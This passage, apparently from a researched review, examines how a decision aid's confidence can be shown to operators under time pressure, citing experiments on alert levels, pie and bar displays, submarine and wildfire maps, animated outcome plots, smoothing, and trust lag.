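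Wickens and Colcombe found no such saving in a simulated cockpit. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. A two-level system warned only of predicted conflicts, while a three-level system added a "maybe" alert. The extra level brought no general benefit. It made tracking about 7% less accurate in the first experiment, and in the second it made the pilots worse at detecting conflicts when tracking was difficult.

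Two features of the design may explain this. The "maybe" alert marked aircraft that would pass 3 or 4 miles away, at the limit for a conflict, and the pilots could see on the traffic display that these were close calls. The extra level also caused more interruptions. In the first experiment, a block of about 80 aircraft produced 46 alerts with two levels and 58 with three. Adding a level by dividing existing alerts, as in the chemical plant, avoids the extra interruptions.

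### When fewer levels are enough

Some aids give too few distinct confidence values to justify a fine scale. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined six language models that rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and for every model the three most common values accounted for more than 78% of the answers. A shorter scale doesn't necessarily help. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), a model asked for a number from 0 to 9 used seven values, mostly 8 and 9. A designer who wants people to check the least certain tenth of such answers may find no cut-off that separates them from the rest. The numbers still have some use, because the models in *Rescaling confidence* tended to give higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones.

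Even an aid that uses the whole scale needs a long record to justify it. Suppose the designer wants to confirm that the aid really is right more often at one level than at the next. If the levels are d apart and the aid is right with probability p, a rough guide to the number of past cases needed at each level is:

n = 8 × p × (1 − p)/d²

Near 80% confidence, making the gap between adjacent levels twice as large as its standard error takes 32 cases per level for steps of 20 percentage points, 512 for steps of 5 points, and 12,800 for steps of 1 point. Few aids in the field will have that many recorded cases, especially for rare targets.

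This is a reason to avoid implying too much accuracy, but not necessarily a reason to use a traffic-light display. Displaying 81% instead of 79% is a trivial error, but if the display turns from yellow to green at 80%, the same error changes the colour. Rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% avoids false precision without creating such a large jump.

*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends expressing confidence in categories, with numbers where people expect statistics, and turning confidence into suggested actions where possible. Categories make sense when there are only two actions, the penalties are fixed and the operator has no independent evidence. Two levels are then enough, because the designer can work out the best boundary between them in advance. A radar operator who has other information about a contact needs more levels. So does a crew whose rules of engagement may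 change, because new rules move the point at which it should fire. Somebody would have to reset a two-level alarm before the crew could safely follow it.

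## Which formats can be read at a glance while doing something else?

Extra levels of confidence are useful only if the operator has time to tell them apart. Someone who is also watching other contacts and answering the radio may have about a second to read the aid's confidence.

In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked by accuracy the visual judgments people make when reading graphs. Judging position along a common scale was the most accurate, followed by length and angle, then area, with shading and colour saturation near the bottom. On this ranking, people should read a bar in a fixed frame more precisely than a pie, because they only have to see where the bar ends, while a pie requires them to judge angle or area.

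The ranking is by accuracy, and the most accurate format isn't always the quickest to read. People immediately notice one red symbol among twenty grey ones, but few could say what percentage that shade of red stands for. Colour can therefore help people find a contact quickly, even if they can't judge its confidence accurately from the shade.

If an operator reads a graphic by averaging a series of glimpses, each with its own random error, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the viewing time. An error of 10 percentage points after one second would be 20 points after a quarter of a second and 5 points after four seconds. For the operator who is 70% sure that a contact is friendly when the aid shows "hostile" at 80%, misreadings would cause about 8 extra mistakes in 100 such contacts after a quarter of a second, 4 after one second and 0.6 after four. Looking for four seconds instead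 of one prevents slightly fewer mistakes than looking for one second instead of a quarter, so a busy operator is usually right to look away early.

A number doesn't work like this. It is useless until the operator has read the digits, and looking at it for longer adds nothing.

### Reading confidence during a block game

Price's (2012) Clemson University dissertation, *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, compared most of the common formats while students were also doing another task. Thirty students took part, and Price analysed the results of 29 after a computer malfunction. A display at the side of the screen showed 25%, 50% or 75% confidence, and the students pressed 1, 2 or 3 to identify the level.

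There were eleven displays. One was a plain number. The others were five graphics, each with and without the number:

- a partly filled bar
- a pie chart
- a patch of colour from a heat-map scale
- evaluative categories, which use labels to suggest how good or bad a level is
- a cartoon face that ranged from sad to happy

The students saw each display six times with nothing else to do and six times while playing a game similar to Tetris, in which they lined up blocks of the same colour. Price told them to put the game first and use any spare attention for the displays.

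The table shows the average time in seconds to identify the level. A dash means that Price gives the time only in a graph.

| Display | No game, graphic only | No game, with number | Game, graphic only | Game, with number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 1.04 | 1.03 | – | – |
| Pie | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.98 | 1.60 |
| Colour | 1.52 | – | – | – |
| Categories | 1.12 | 1.06 | – | 2.01 |
| Face | 1.40 | 1.23 | 1.90 | – |

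The plain number, two digits and a percent sign, took 1.12 seconds to read without the game, and most of the graphics were no quicker. Colour alone was significantly slower than the plain number, both bars, the numbered pie and both category displays. The plain face was significantly slower than the numbered bar, the numbered pie and both category displays, and the plain pie was slower than both category displays. The numbered face was also slower than the numbered pie and the numbered categories.

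The game made people slower overall, and only three differences between displays remained significant. People read the numbered pie faster than the plain pie, the plain face and the numbered categories. (One line of Price's results gives the numbered pie's time during the game as 1.08 seconds, but 1.60 appears everywhere else and is much more plausible.)

The displays ranked differently on accuracy. Without the game, students averaged 5.86 correct answers out of 6 with the plain number and 5.83 with the plain categories, both significantly better than 5.21 with the plain pie. During the game, they averaged 4.79 with the numbered colour patch, significantly better than with the plain face (4.26), colour alone (4.14) or the plain bar (4.07). Cleveland and McGill's ranking wouldn't have predicted that the bar, which was among the fastest displays without the game, would be among the least accurate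 during it.

Price had expected faces to do well because people recognise emotions automatically. But after recognising a sad face, people still have to work out that it means 25%, and this extra step may explain the delay. Colour probably has the same problem, since the students had to remember which level each colour stood for.

The results suggest that adding the number improved performance, although Price concluded that it didn't. During the game, people answered 0.38 seconds faster with the pie when the number was added, and with the colour patch they got over half an answer more right out of six. An operator checking twenty contacts in turn would save nearly eight seconds with the pie. People may have read the digits and ignored the graphic.

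For a later experiment on whether people follow an aid's advice, Price chose the numbered pie because it was quick to read and because the game hadn't reduced accuracy. This seems to mix up two displays. The game significantly reduced accuracy with the numbered pie, as it did with seven others. The exceptions were the plain pie and the two colour displays, and even the plain pie's average fell from 5.64 to 4.56 in that comparison, which is hardly steady. (Price gives the plain pie's average without the game as both 5.64 and 5.21. The degrees of freedom in the analysis imply that it covered only 25 people, which might account for the difference.)

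The three levels also favoured the pie. A quarter of a pie makes a right angle and half makes a straight line, so people can recognise both without estimating. They would probably find it harder to tell 60% from 70%, and a difference like that can reverse an operator's decision.

A more serious gap is that Price didn't compare game scores between displays. Students cleared an average of 88.7 blocks while also reading confidence levels, but some formats may have distracted them from the game more than others. For a radar operator, a display that takes two seconds to read and doesn't disrupt the main task could be better than one that takes 1.6 seconds and causes a missed contact.

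### Finding a submarine without doing sums

A format can also save time by sparing people a calculation. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2013) studied this with US Navy submarine officers. To avoid revealing itself, a submarine usually listens for other vessels instead of sending out sound. Listening gives only the direction of a noise and the time it arrived. The crew has to work out the other vessel's range, course and speed, and several answers may fit the same data.

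The officers had to manoeuvre a simulated submarine and decide when they knew enough about a contact to fire a torpedo. The torpedo had its own homing sonar, so the estimate didn't have to be perfect, and waiting too long could reveal the submarine's position. Each officer worked through one scenario with a table of the most likely solutions and another with a graphical display of the contact's possible positions and movements.

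All fifteen officers who finished were instructors at the Navy's submarine school. Seven counted as experts because they taught the skills the task required, and the other eight taught subjects such as navigation.

| | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| Spatial display | 80% |
| Table | 62% |
| Experts, both displays | 84% |
| Non-experts, both displays | 54% |
| Non-experts, spatial display | 75% |

The display made no difference to the experts. Non-experts did much better with the spatial display than with the table, nearly matching the experts. If they did the same number of runs with each display, their hit rate with the table must have been only about one in three.

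The officers also talked aloud as they worked. Remarks that showed mental effort, such as a conclusion they couldn't have read directly from the screen, made up 27% of what they said with the spatial display and 31% with the table. Kirschenbaum and colleagues argue that with a spatial display people don't have to turn numbers into a picture, and that experts have practised doing so often enough to manage with either display.

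That explanation is reasonable, but the statistics are less reliable than they look. The paper counts 27 hits and 10 misses, although fifteen people doing two runs each should produce 30 results, not 37. With 37 results split evenly between the displays, hit rates of 80% and 62% give a chi-squared value of about 1.5, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance, but the paper reports 6.5. The spatial display also contained somewhat more information than the table, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

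The experiment also doesn't show that the spatial display was faster, despite the claim in the paper's discussion section. Officers took an average of 582 seconds per decision with it and 695 with the table, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also had far more time than a Patriot crew. Mental translation probably matters more when time is short, and even an expert might then struggle to do it while listening to the radio, but somebody would have to test that.

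### Does the best format change when time is short?

Few experiments have varied the format and the time pressure together, which is needed to answer this question. Air defence would be the obvious setting. *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014) reports a test with 22 experienced air traffic operators, who had a few minutes to identify and prioritise targets. Only one of the two groups saw the uncertainty in the sensor data, shown as line thickness, semi-transparent circles around positions and a track quality value from 0 to 1.

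The operators with the uncertainty display needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification, and took no longer and reported no more workload. They also labelled more targets hostile or suspect and gave them higher priority, perhaps because they were preparing for the worst case. The display had no significant effect on correct detections, misses or false alarms. So an experienced operator can apparently take in several uncertainty cues without slowing down. But the study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect on errors. It also compared some uncertainty information with none, so a designer can't use it to choose between formats.

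The best evidence on format and time pressure comes from a 2016 wildfire study, summarised in *Evaluating the impact of visualization of risk upon emergency route-planning* (Cheong, Kinkeldey and colleagues, 2019). Across its three experiments, 180 participants saw the risk as text or on one of five kinds of map, then decided whether to stay in a place threatened by fire or leave. They earned money for good decisions. According to the University of Melbourne's *Red Alert*, participants had five seconds for each decision in the second experiment and a competing task in the third.

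When people had enough time and no distractions, they did about equally well with every format. Under time pressure, they did best with a map that showed risk as a spectrum of hues. They did less well with maps that cartographers would consider better designed, such as those using shades of one colour. Text was among the worst formats, along with maps that showed only a simplified boundary.

So time pressure exposed existing differences between the formats, which people with more time could make up for by looking again or thinking harder. A designer who tests displays on relaxed volunteers could easily conclude that the format doesn't matter.

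Colour may have done well here, despite being slow in Price's experiment, because the tasks differed. Price's students had to turn a colour into one of three percentages. The wildfire participants only had to decide whether to stay or leave, so they could learn a rule such as "leave if it's orange or red" without thinking about percentages. People can also name different hues, but they may struggle to match a medium blue on a map to one of five blues in a key.

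That shortcut works only when the same level of risk always calls for the same action, which isn't the case for an operator who has other evidence about each contact. The poor result for text also isn't evidence against putting a short number beside an icon, because reading a description of fire risk in five seconds is much harder than reading "80%".

Other experiments suggest that the effect of time pressure depends on the task. When people chose helicopter landing sites from maps of mountainous terrain, neither time pressure nor showing the uncertainty changed their accuracy. In the Toronto experiments, the mesh's advantage over the pie shrank when people saw the scenes only briefly, but the task was also different.

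Formats can also make hurried people more or less cautious. *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* describes a study of 81 people living near a New Zealand volcano. Under pressure, maps with zones graded from low to high hazard could lead to more cautious decisions than maps showing the area each hazard might reach separately. The graded maps could also make the threat seem greater while drawing less visual attention. More caution is usually helpful near a volcano, but in air defence it could lead someone to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

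*The Effect of cognitive load on decision making with graphically displayed uncertainty* (2014) found that people under mental load could still read the basic features of uncertainty graphs, but did worse at tasks that required more deliberate thought. Load also affected some graphs more than others. An operator might therefore read "80%" correctly in the middle of an attack but fail to combine it with the evidence from the radar track, and Price's experiment tested only the reading.

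### When is it good to slow people down?

A format that is slower to read may sometimes be better, because people who take longer may also think more carefully about the aid's advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* reports a 2023 finding by Prabhudesai and colleagues that users had to slow down to process information about an AI's uncertainty.

Other researchers have deliberately slowed people down, a method they call cognitive forcing. In a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, obstacles to a quick answer reduced people's over-reliance on an AI. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AIs Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* lists a checklist and a timer that blocks hasty answers as examples. When a simulated AI made deliberately wrong suggestions, people performed better with such obstacles than with explanations of the AI's advice. People disliked the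 obstacles, though professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may be more willing to tolerate them.

Cheong and colleagues asked 58 students to plan routes through a flooded road network, using maps that showed the risk of a blocked road in six different ways. The students tended to respond more slowly and choose safer routes with the symbols they liked less. Cheong and colleagues suggest that people may pay closer attention when a map takes more effort. With only six designs, something else about the unpopular ones could have caused the difference. A safer route can also be longer, which matters if someone is waiting for supplies.

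Whether it is worth slowing down depends largely on what else is waiting. Suppose an operator has one minute. A quick decision takes 4 seconds and is right 80% of the time, while a careful one takes 10 seconds and is right 90% of the time. If the operator never gets to a contact, the crew uses the aid's label, which is right 65% of the time.

| Contacts in the minute | Correct if the operator is quick with all of them | Correct if the operator is careful with as many as possible |
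|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

With 6 contacts, the operator has time to consider each one carefully and should do so. With 15, being that careful leaves nine contacts with no attention and makes the total worse. With 10, the best plan is to decide quickly on all of them, which takes 40 seconds, and use the remaining 20 seconds to think harder about three. The aid's confidence can help the operator choose which three.

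A display that is hard to read slows the operator on every contact, even those that need no thought. A number or simple graphic readable in about a second leaves time to think about "hostile, 55%" and move on from "friendly, 99%". A doctor with ten minutes for one patient could reasonably accept a compulsory checklist as well. The Patriot crew had less than a minute, and a timer that blocked a quick answer would have taken some of that time.

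## How should confidence that changes from moment to moment be shown?

Most experiments on confidence displays show a confidence level that stays fixed while people read it, but a decision aid in real use may revise its confidence several times a second.

An aid's confidence can change as it gathers more evidence about a fixed fact. Suppose an aid starts with a 50% probability that a contact is hostile, and each radar sweep gives a result 1.5 times as likely from a hostile contact as from a friendly one. Each sweep multiplies the odds that the contact is hostile by 1.5, so the aid's confidence rises from 50% to 60%, 69%, 77% and 84% over four sweeps. Confidence can also change because conditions change. For example, thickening fog makes a self-driving car less reliable at everything it does.

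A designer can show the current confidence as a number or bar that updates, and can add a trend line to show recent values. Another option is a flickering display that shows one possible answer at a time. If the aid is 80% confident that an object is hostile, the hostile symbol appears in about four frames out of five, and the viewer gets a sense of the proportion by watching.

Is the recent past worth showing? An operator who sees that a contact has climbed from 55% to 75% in ten seconds may expect it to go on to 85%. If the aid is calibrated and uses all its evidence, that expectation is wrong:

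average future confidence = present confidence

If an aid can predict that its confidence that a contact is hostile will reach 85%, it should display 85% now. A contact whose rating has risen to 75% is therefore no more likely to be hostile than one whose rating has fallen to 75%, but a trend line could lead the operator to treat them differently.

A trend line is useful when conditions change gradually. Fog that has thickened for ten minutes may well keep thickening, so a driver can use the trend to prepare. The line also shows anyone who has just looked back at the screen what they missed.

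### Pilots in simulated icing

The best-known test of changing confidence took place in a flight simulator. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who has chosen the wrong response needs to notice quickly. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reported an earlier experiment in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with no aid, with an aid that showed the state of the icing problem, or with one that told them what to do. Accurate information helped, but when the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the aid gave commands or the icing condition was unfamiliar.

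McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots could avoid such errors if they knew how confident the aid was. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with an aid that used a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw its confidence, continually updated. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes the display as a trend display with the current level and its recent history.

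The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The reversals are the most interesting result because a pilot who has already acted on the aid's advice has to give up a plan as well as doubt the aid. A fall in displayed confidence may make that easier by giving the pilot a second reason to think the plan is wrong.

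This is good evidence for showing pilots case-by-case confidence, but it doesn't favour one format over another. The comparison group wasn't shown case-by-case confidence in any form, so a plain percentage might have worked equally well. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the current level from that of the trend, since the same pilots saw both.

People can respond to changing confidence but not respond enough. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had 41 students look for an enemy target in a simulated radar image shown for one second. An aid then showed a 25%, 50% or 75% probability that a target was present, as a coloured bar with a number. The probability changed between images but not during one. Students reported more targets when the aid was more confident. With the clearer images, their false-alarm rate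 also rose, from 26% at the lowest confidence to 63% at the highest.

False alarms should rise with the displayed confidence, because a sensible person demands less evidence when a target is more likely. Spain and Bliss, however, regard the extra false alarms as a drawback and compare them to automation bias, in which people follow a machine instead of thinking. A calculation from the students' averages suggests that they were right about 70% of the time at both 75% and 25% confidence. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had ignored the image, always reporting a target at 75% confidence and never reporting one at 25%. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed target, these students relied on the displayed confidence too little.

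### Showing confidence as a flicker

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible outcome, drawn at random from the estimated probabilities. Viewers can judge how likely an outcome is by noticing how often it appears, without needing to understand a probability scale.

Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, compared the method with two static charts. They asked 288 people about the amounts of dissolved chemicals in vials of seawater. Some saw error bars, some violin plots (shapes that are widest at the most common values), and others an animation that changed every 0.4 seconds.

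The animation was far better than the static charts for comparing two quantities. When people estimated how often a vial held more of chemical B than of chemical A, their average error was between 9 and 13 percentage points with the animation, and between 35 and 63 with the static charts. Viewers of the animation could see which amount was larger in each frame. They could also see when the two amounts rose and fell together, which the static charts couldn't show.

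Animation, violin plots and error bars mostly gave similar results for a single quantity. But when the values varied widely, people estimated the average less accurately with the animation, with an error of 9.6 parts per million, compared with 4.2 for violin plots and 2.1 for error bars.

Animation adds little to the display of an aid's confidence in one label, because that confidence is a single quantity. It would be more useful for a question such as which of two aircraft will reach the ship first. Each frame could show one possible pair of positions, and the operator would see which aircraft was ahead.

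Time is the main obstacle. A viewer who watches n frames sees only a sample, and the typical error in judging a probability p from it is:

√[p × (1 − p)/n]

For a probability of 80%, the standard error is 18 percentage points after 5 frames and 4 points after 89. Hullman and colleagues' participants watched a median of 89 frames, which takes about 36 seconds at 0.4 seconds a frame.

In the earlier example, the operator is 70% sure that a contact is friendly, while the aid is 80% confident that it is hostile. The operator should follow the aid, but chance may make the hostile symbol appear in fewer than 70% of the frames. Even if they counted perfectly, 26% of operators who watched for 2 seconds would see this, as would 16% of those who watched for 6 seconds and 11% of those who watched for 10. Within those 10 seconds, the aid may have changed its estimate, and the first frames would be out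 of date.

The operator also has to know what the flicker means. A symbol might switch between hostile and friendly because the aid steadily gives each a 50% chance and picks which to show at random, or because the aid's best guess is changing. Random switching adds no new information, but the operator might need to act on a change in the best guess.

Animation can still help people who have time to watch it. Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, asked people which of two underlying trends had probably produced a noisy series of figures. People who saw animated samples of the two trends could answer correctly on weaker evidence than people who saw error bars or all the sampled lines at once. The task resembles reading a jobs report in a newspaper, where the reader doesn't have to react quickly.

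### Dots that stay still

A frequency format can show the same outcomes all at once, so the viewer counts dots instead of remembering frames. In a quantile dotplot, each dot on a timeline stands for an equal share of the probability. If 50 dots show when a bus may arrive, each represents a 2% chance, and the dots pile up around the most likely times. A rider willing to accept a 10% chance of missing the bus can count the first five dots and reach the stop just before the sixth.

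Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested whether this leads to better decisions. Their analysis covers 408 people, each of whom decided up to 40 times when to go to a bus stop. Participants earned coins for time spent on something worthwhile and lost coins for waiting, and the coins became a cash bonus. The researchers scored each decision by its expected payoff as a share of the best possible, so that luck with the bus's arrival didn't affect the score.

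People who saw 50 dots reached 97% of the best possible payoff by the last decision, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the most likely bus arrival time. Their decisions were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 4 points lower than the other group's. People who saw a cumulative curve, which shows the chance at each minute that the bus has yet to arrive, did nearly as well as those who saw the dots.

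Sentences gave uneven results. Some people read a sentence giving a 60%, 85% or 99% chance that the bus would arrive at a given time or later. The 60% and 99% versions worked nearly as well as a plot with 20 dots, but the 85% version worked little better than no uncertainty information. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a sentence with one probability can't be adjusted to a rider's priorities. Someone heading for an important meeting may want to be 99% sure of catching the bus, while someone meeting friends for lunch may be happy with 85%. The dots let both riders choose how sure to be.

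Better estimates came with better decisions here, but that isn't always the case. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) tested intervals, density curves, animated outcomes and quantile dotplots, and found that the formats that helped people estimate effect size most accurately weren't the best for decisions.

The bus forecasts also stayed still while people read them, and participants improved with practice. A dotplot that rearranged itself every second would be much harder to count. A dotplot also needs a range of outcomes to spread the dots over. An aid could use one to show when a missile will arrive, but "hostile, 80%" has only two outcomes, so eight filled dots out of ten would give the operator no more information than the number.

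### A bar and ten dots, ten times a second

Gardony and colleagues placed a bar or a row of ten dots above a headset's target box and updated it ten times a second. They tested 36 soldiers but left seven out of the analysis, for reasons such as discomfort and drowsiness. A figure walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier judged from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian. The camouflage was either clearly one side's or a mixture of both. The soldiers used the bar, the dots and the plain box in separate blocks.

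Gardony and colleagues based the bar and dots on hypothetical outcome plots, but each update showed the estimated probability that the figure was an enemy, not a single outcome ("friend" or "enemy"). The estimates were erratic at first and became steadier and more accurate as the figure approached.

Neither display clearly changed the overall error rate, but the pattern of errors changed for distant figures in clear camouflage. The first two columns below give the share of "enemy" answers and the share of "friendly" answers that were wrong. The last two are calculated from the first two, given that the task had equal numbers of friends and enemies.

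| Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong | Friends called enemies | Enemies called friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 18% | 38% | 10% | 55% |
| Bar | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Ten dots | 33% | 37% | 29% | 42% |

With the plain box, soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy", and usually right when they did, more often than when they answered "friendly". With the bar or dots, this gap in accuracy disappeared because their "enemy" answers became less accurate, while their "friendly" answers hardly changed. Gardony and colleagues interpret the result as greater trust in the aid when a target is hard to see. That may be true, but although the soldiers found more enemies, they also mistook three or four times as many friends for enemies. For figures that started nearby, the gap remained with all three displays.

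Haste may explain why the aid's estimate helped so little. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), the previous study by Gardony and colleagues, had figures that started 50 metres away and took about 16 seconds to arrive, and the average response took 15.7 seconds. In the 2024 test, the researchers added points and a small risk that the enemy would shoot first, which cut the average to 3.3 seconds. A soldier who answers that early sees the aid's estimate near its worst. Soldiers in the 2024 test were wrong about 27% of figures in clear camouflage, against 6.6% for the 40 soldiers in the 2022 study. Other changes to the task may have contributed, but the hurry probably mattered more than any of the displays.

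The evidence for the change in errors is also weak. For distant figures, the plausible range for wrong "enemy" answers is 6% to 34% with the plain box and 20% to 47% with the dots, so the two overlap considerably. For the bar, the paper's table gives an estimate of 39% but a range of 1% to 22%, which is impossible because the range should contain the estimate. The range may be a copying error, since the same one appears beside the plain box for nearby figures. The reported difference between the bar's "enemy" and "friendly" errors is zero, which fits an estimate of 39%. Even the original gap between these errors with the plain box is slightly uncertain, since its range just reaches zero.

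Gardony and colleagues left response times out of their analysis because a programming fault had added a variable delay of about a second to those for distant figures. It is therefore unknown whether the moving displays slowed the soldiers down, which would have been useful to know for a display that changes ten times a second.

### How much should the designer smooth the display?

Taylor met the same problem in a project to help pilots supervise an autonomous fighter in a simulated dogfight. The software reassessed the fight several times a second, and one lesson was to slow the changes down to a speed that people can perceive. A simple way to do this is to mix each new estimate with the value already on the screen:

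new displayed value = a × latest estimate + (1 − a) × old displayed value

A smaller a makes the display steadier but slower to show a real change. If each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the error on the screen has a standard deviation of 10 × √[a/(2 − a)] points. In the table, the display updates ten times a second and the aid's confidence suddenly falls from 90% to 40%.

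| a | Random error on screen | Time until the display falls below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 10 points | 0.1 seconds |
| 0.1 | 2.3 points | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.02 | 1.0 point | 2.6 seconds |

Light smoothing removes most of the jitter and adds half a second of delay. Heavier smoothing improves steadiness by about one more point but adds another two seconds, which isn't worthwhile for a soldier who decides in 3.3 seconds.

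Rounding makes jitter worse. Gardony and colleagues' display rounded each estimate to the nearest 10%, so a move from 74% to 76% would fill another dot, while a move from 66% to 74% would leave the display unchanged. A designer who wants to use dots could wait until the estimate is a few points past the rounding boundary before adding or removing one.

Jitter can also be a sign that the aid needs fixing. If its confidence regularly jumps up and falls straight back, an observer can predict the fall, but changes in a well-calibrated estimate shouldn't be predictable. Such an aid is giving too much weight to its latest reading, and smoothing may make its confidence more accurate as well as easier to read.

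### Displays for drivers

Drivers of partly automated cars may look away for minutes and then have to take over within seconds. In a 2013 experiment by Helldin and colleagues, a row of seven bars on the instrument panel showed how uncertain the automation was. Compared with drivers without the bars, those who had them spent longer looking away from the road and doing other things, but took over faster when they had to. Presumably they could see from the bars when it was safe to look away.

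Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, showed confidence with an animated heartbeat and a number for the beats per minute. After about half an hour of practice at taking over, 34 participants sat in a simulator while the car drove itself along a motorway through fog of four densities. They all did a visual search task on a tablet during the drive. Only one group had the heartbeat display. It ran at 50 beats a minute when visibility was about a kilometre and rose to 140 in the thickest fog, and the screen flashed red for half a second at each increase. The automation failed once, with seven seconds left before a collision.

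The drivers shown the heartbeat took over more safely and adjusted where they looked as the level of uncertainty changed. This is impressive because both groups could see the fog. But the display increased workload and interfered with the search task. Some of that interference may be desirable, since a driver in thick fog should be watching the road.

The animated heart shows a level slowly. At 50 beats a minute, the driver must watch for 1.2 seconds to see the gap between two beats, but can read the number beside it at a glance. The number isn't a probability, so a driver can learn that 110 is worse than 80, but not how likely the car is to fail at 110.

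Both driving experiments, like the icing study, compared a display with no display. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) instead compared different ways of showing a car's predictions and planned manoeuvres, in two online studies with 280 and 238 people. They found that colour conveyed uncertainty best, but their participants watched videos and never had to take over the driving.

### When trust lags behind the aid

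Without a display, people must learn from experience that an aid has become less reliable, and they learn slowly. Marusich and colleagues review evidence that a person's trust at one moment strongly predicts their trust at the next, and that changes in trust can lag well behind changes in the system. People also react more strongly to failures than to successes, and they adjust their trust less as they gain experience with a system of constant reliability.

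A simple model shows how long the lag could be. Suppose a person's trust moves 5% of the way towards 100% after each correct recommendation and 5% of the way towards zero after each error. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, trust settles at about 90%. If the weather changes and the aid's reliability drops to 60%, trust will still average 78% after ten more recommendations, and an air defence crew may not get that many. After thirty, it will average 66%.

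Suppose instead that errors count double, as the stronger reaction to failures suggests. Trust then falls faster but eventually settles at 43%, well below the aid's reliability. Once the weather clears and the aid is right 90% of the time again, trust recovers to only about 60% after ten recommendations, so the person would still rely on the aid too little.

A current confidence figure could remove much of this lag, because the user doesn't have to wait for errors. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots estimated accuracy better when they were shown current confidence, which suggests that it does. But the user has to look at the display. Reported trust may also change faster or slower than reliance, so a questionnaire could make the lag seem longer or shorter than it is.

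Another approach is to alert people only when their reliance seems wrong. In a 2020 study by Okamura and Yamada that Taylor describes, each of four kinds of cue improved the match between people's trust and the aid's performance. Okamura and Yamada defined over-trust as thinking the aid is better at the task than you are when it is actually worse. To apply this definition, a designer needs running estimates of the aid's reliability, the person's ability and the person's trust, and the last two are hard to measure during a fight.

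Some of Taylor's pilots wanted something simpler, an indicator of how the dogfight was going that appeared only when their aircraft was on the defensive. Kunze and colleagues' heartbeat combined the two ideas. Drivers could check it at any time, and a red flash drew their attention back when uncertainty rose. That suits drivers, who urgently need to know when the aid's confidence falls. An air defence operator may be in equal danger when the aid's confidence in "hostile" suddenly rises, so an alert for that job would have to signal both rises and falls.

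## Does the format change whether people follow the aid at the right times?

A display can make people more careful with an aid yet worsen their decisions. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a person working alone would be right in 60% of any subset of them. The person disregards the aid's advice in 20 cases and decides those alone.

| What the person does | Correct when following the aid | Correct when deciding alone | Total correct |
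|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 80 of 100 | – | 80 |
| Sets aside 20 recommendations at random | 64 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 76 |
| Sets aside 20 recommendations, 12 of them wrong | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 |

People follow the aid equally often in the last two rows, so a study that measured only how often they followed it would find no difference. Rejecting advice helps only when the person is more likely to be right than the aid. In this example, that means more than 40% of the rejected recommendations have to be wrong.

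Rejecting advice at random helps if the aid is bad enough, which is how random hedges could raise accuracy in Kim and colleagues' experiment. If the aid were right half the time, the person in the middle row would get 40 + 12 = 52 cases right instead of 50.

### Choosing drug plans

Price ran a second study in 2012 to test whether the format of a confidence display affects trust and decisions. One hundred people aged 18 to 27 had 45 seconds to find which of 15 prescription drug plans in a table best met three criteria. An aid suggested a plan. Participants could accept it, pick another, or first "peek" at the alternatives, which used up ten seconds. After each choice, they learned whether it was correct.

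Four groups of 20 people each saw the aid's confidence in a different format: a number, a numbered pie chart, a numbered scale with evaluative labels or a cartoon face. A fifth group of 20 saw no confidence display. Price scored reliance from 1 (disagreeing immediately) to 4 (agreeing immediately). The table shows the average scores from the block of trials in which the aid's confidence was accurate.

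| Aid's confidence | Reliance, with a display | Reliance, no display |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.10 | 2.19 |
| 50% | 2.62 | 2.49 |
| 75% | 3.15 | 2.94 |

People relied on the aid more when its confidence was higher, but the last column shows that people who couldn't see the confidence did much the same. They could compare the suggested plan with the criteria and see whether it fitted. Without this control group, the displays would have looked successful, so Price rightly recommends that designers include one when they test a display.

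The four formats didn't differ significantly in their effect on trust, reliance, accuracy or time. In the block where the aid's confidence was accurate, people chose the right plan about 71% of the time with a display and 69% without one. Accepting every suggestion would have been right 50% of the time, so nearly all the improvement over that came from checking the table.

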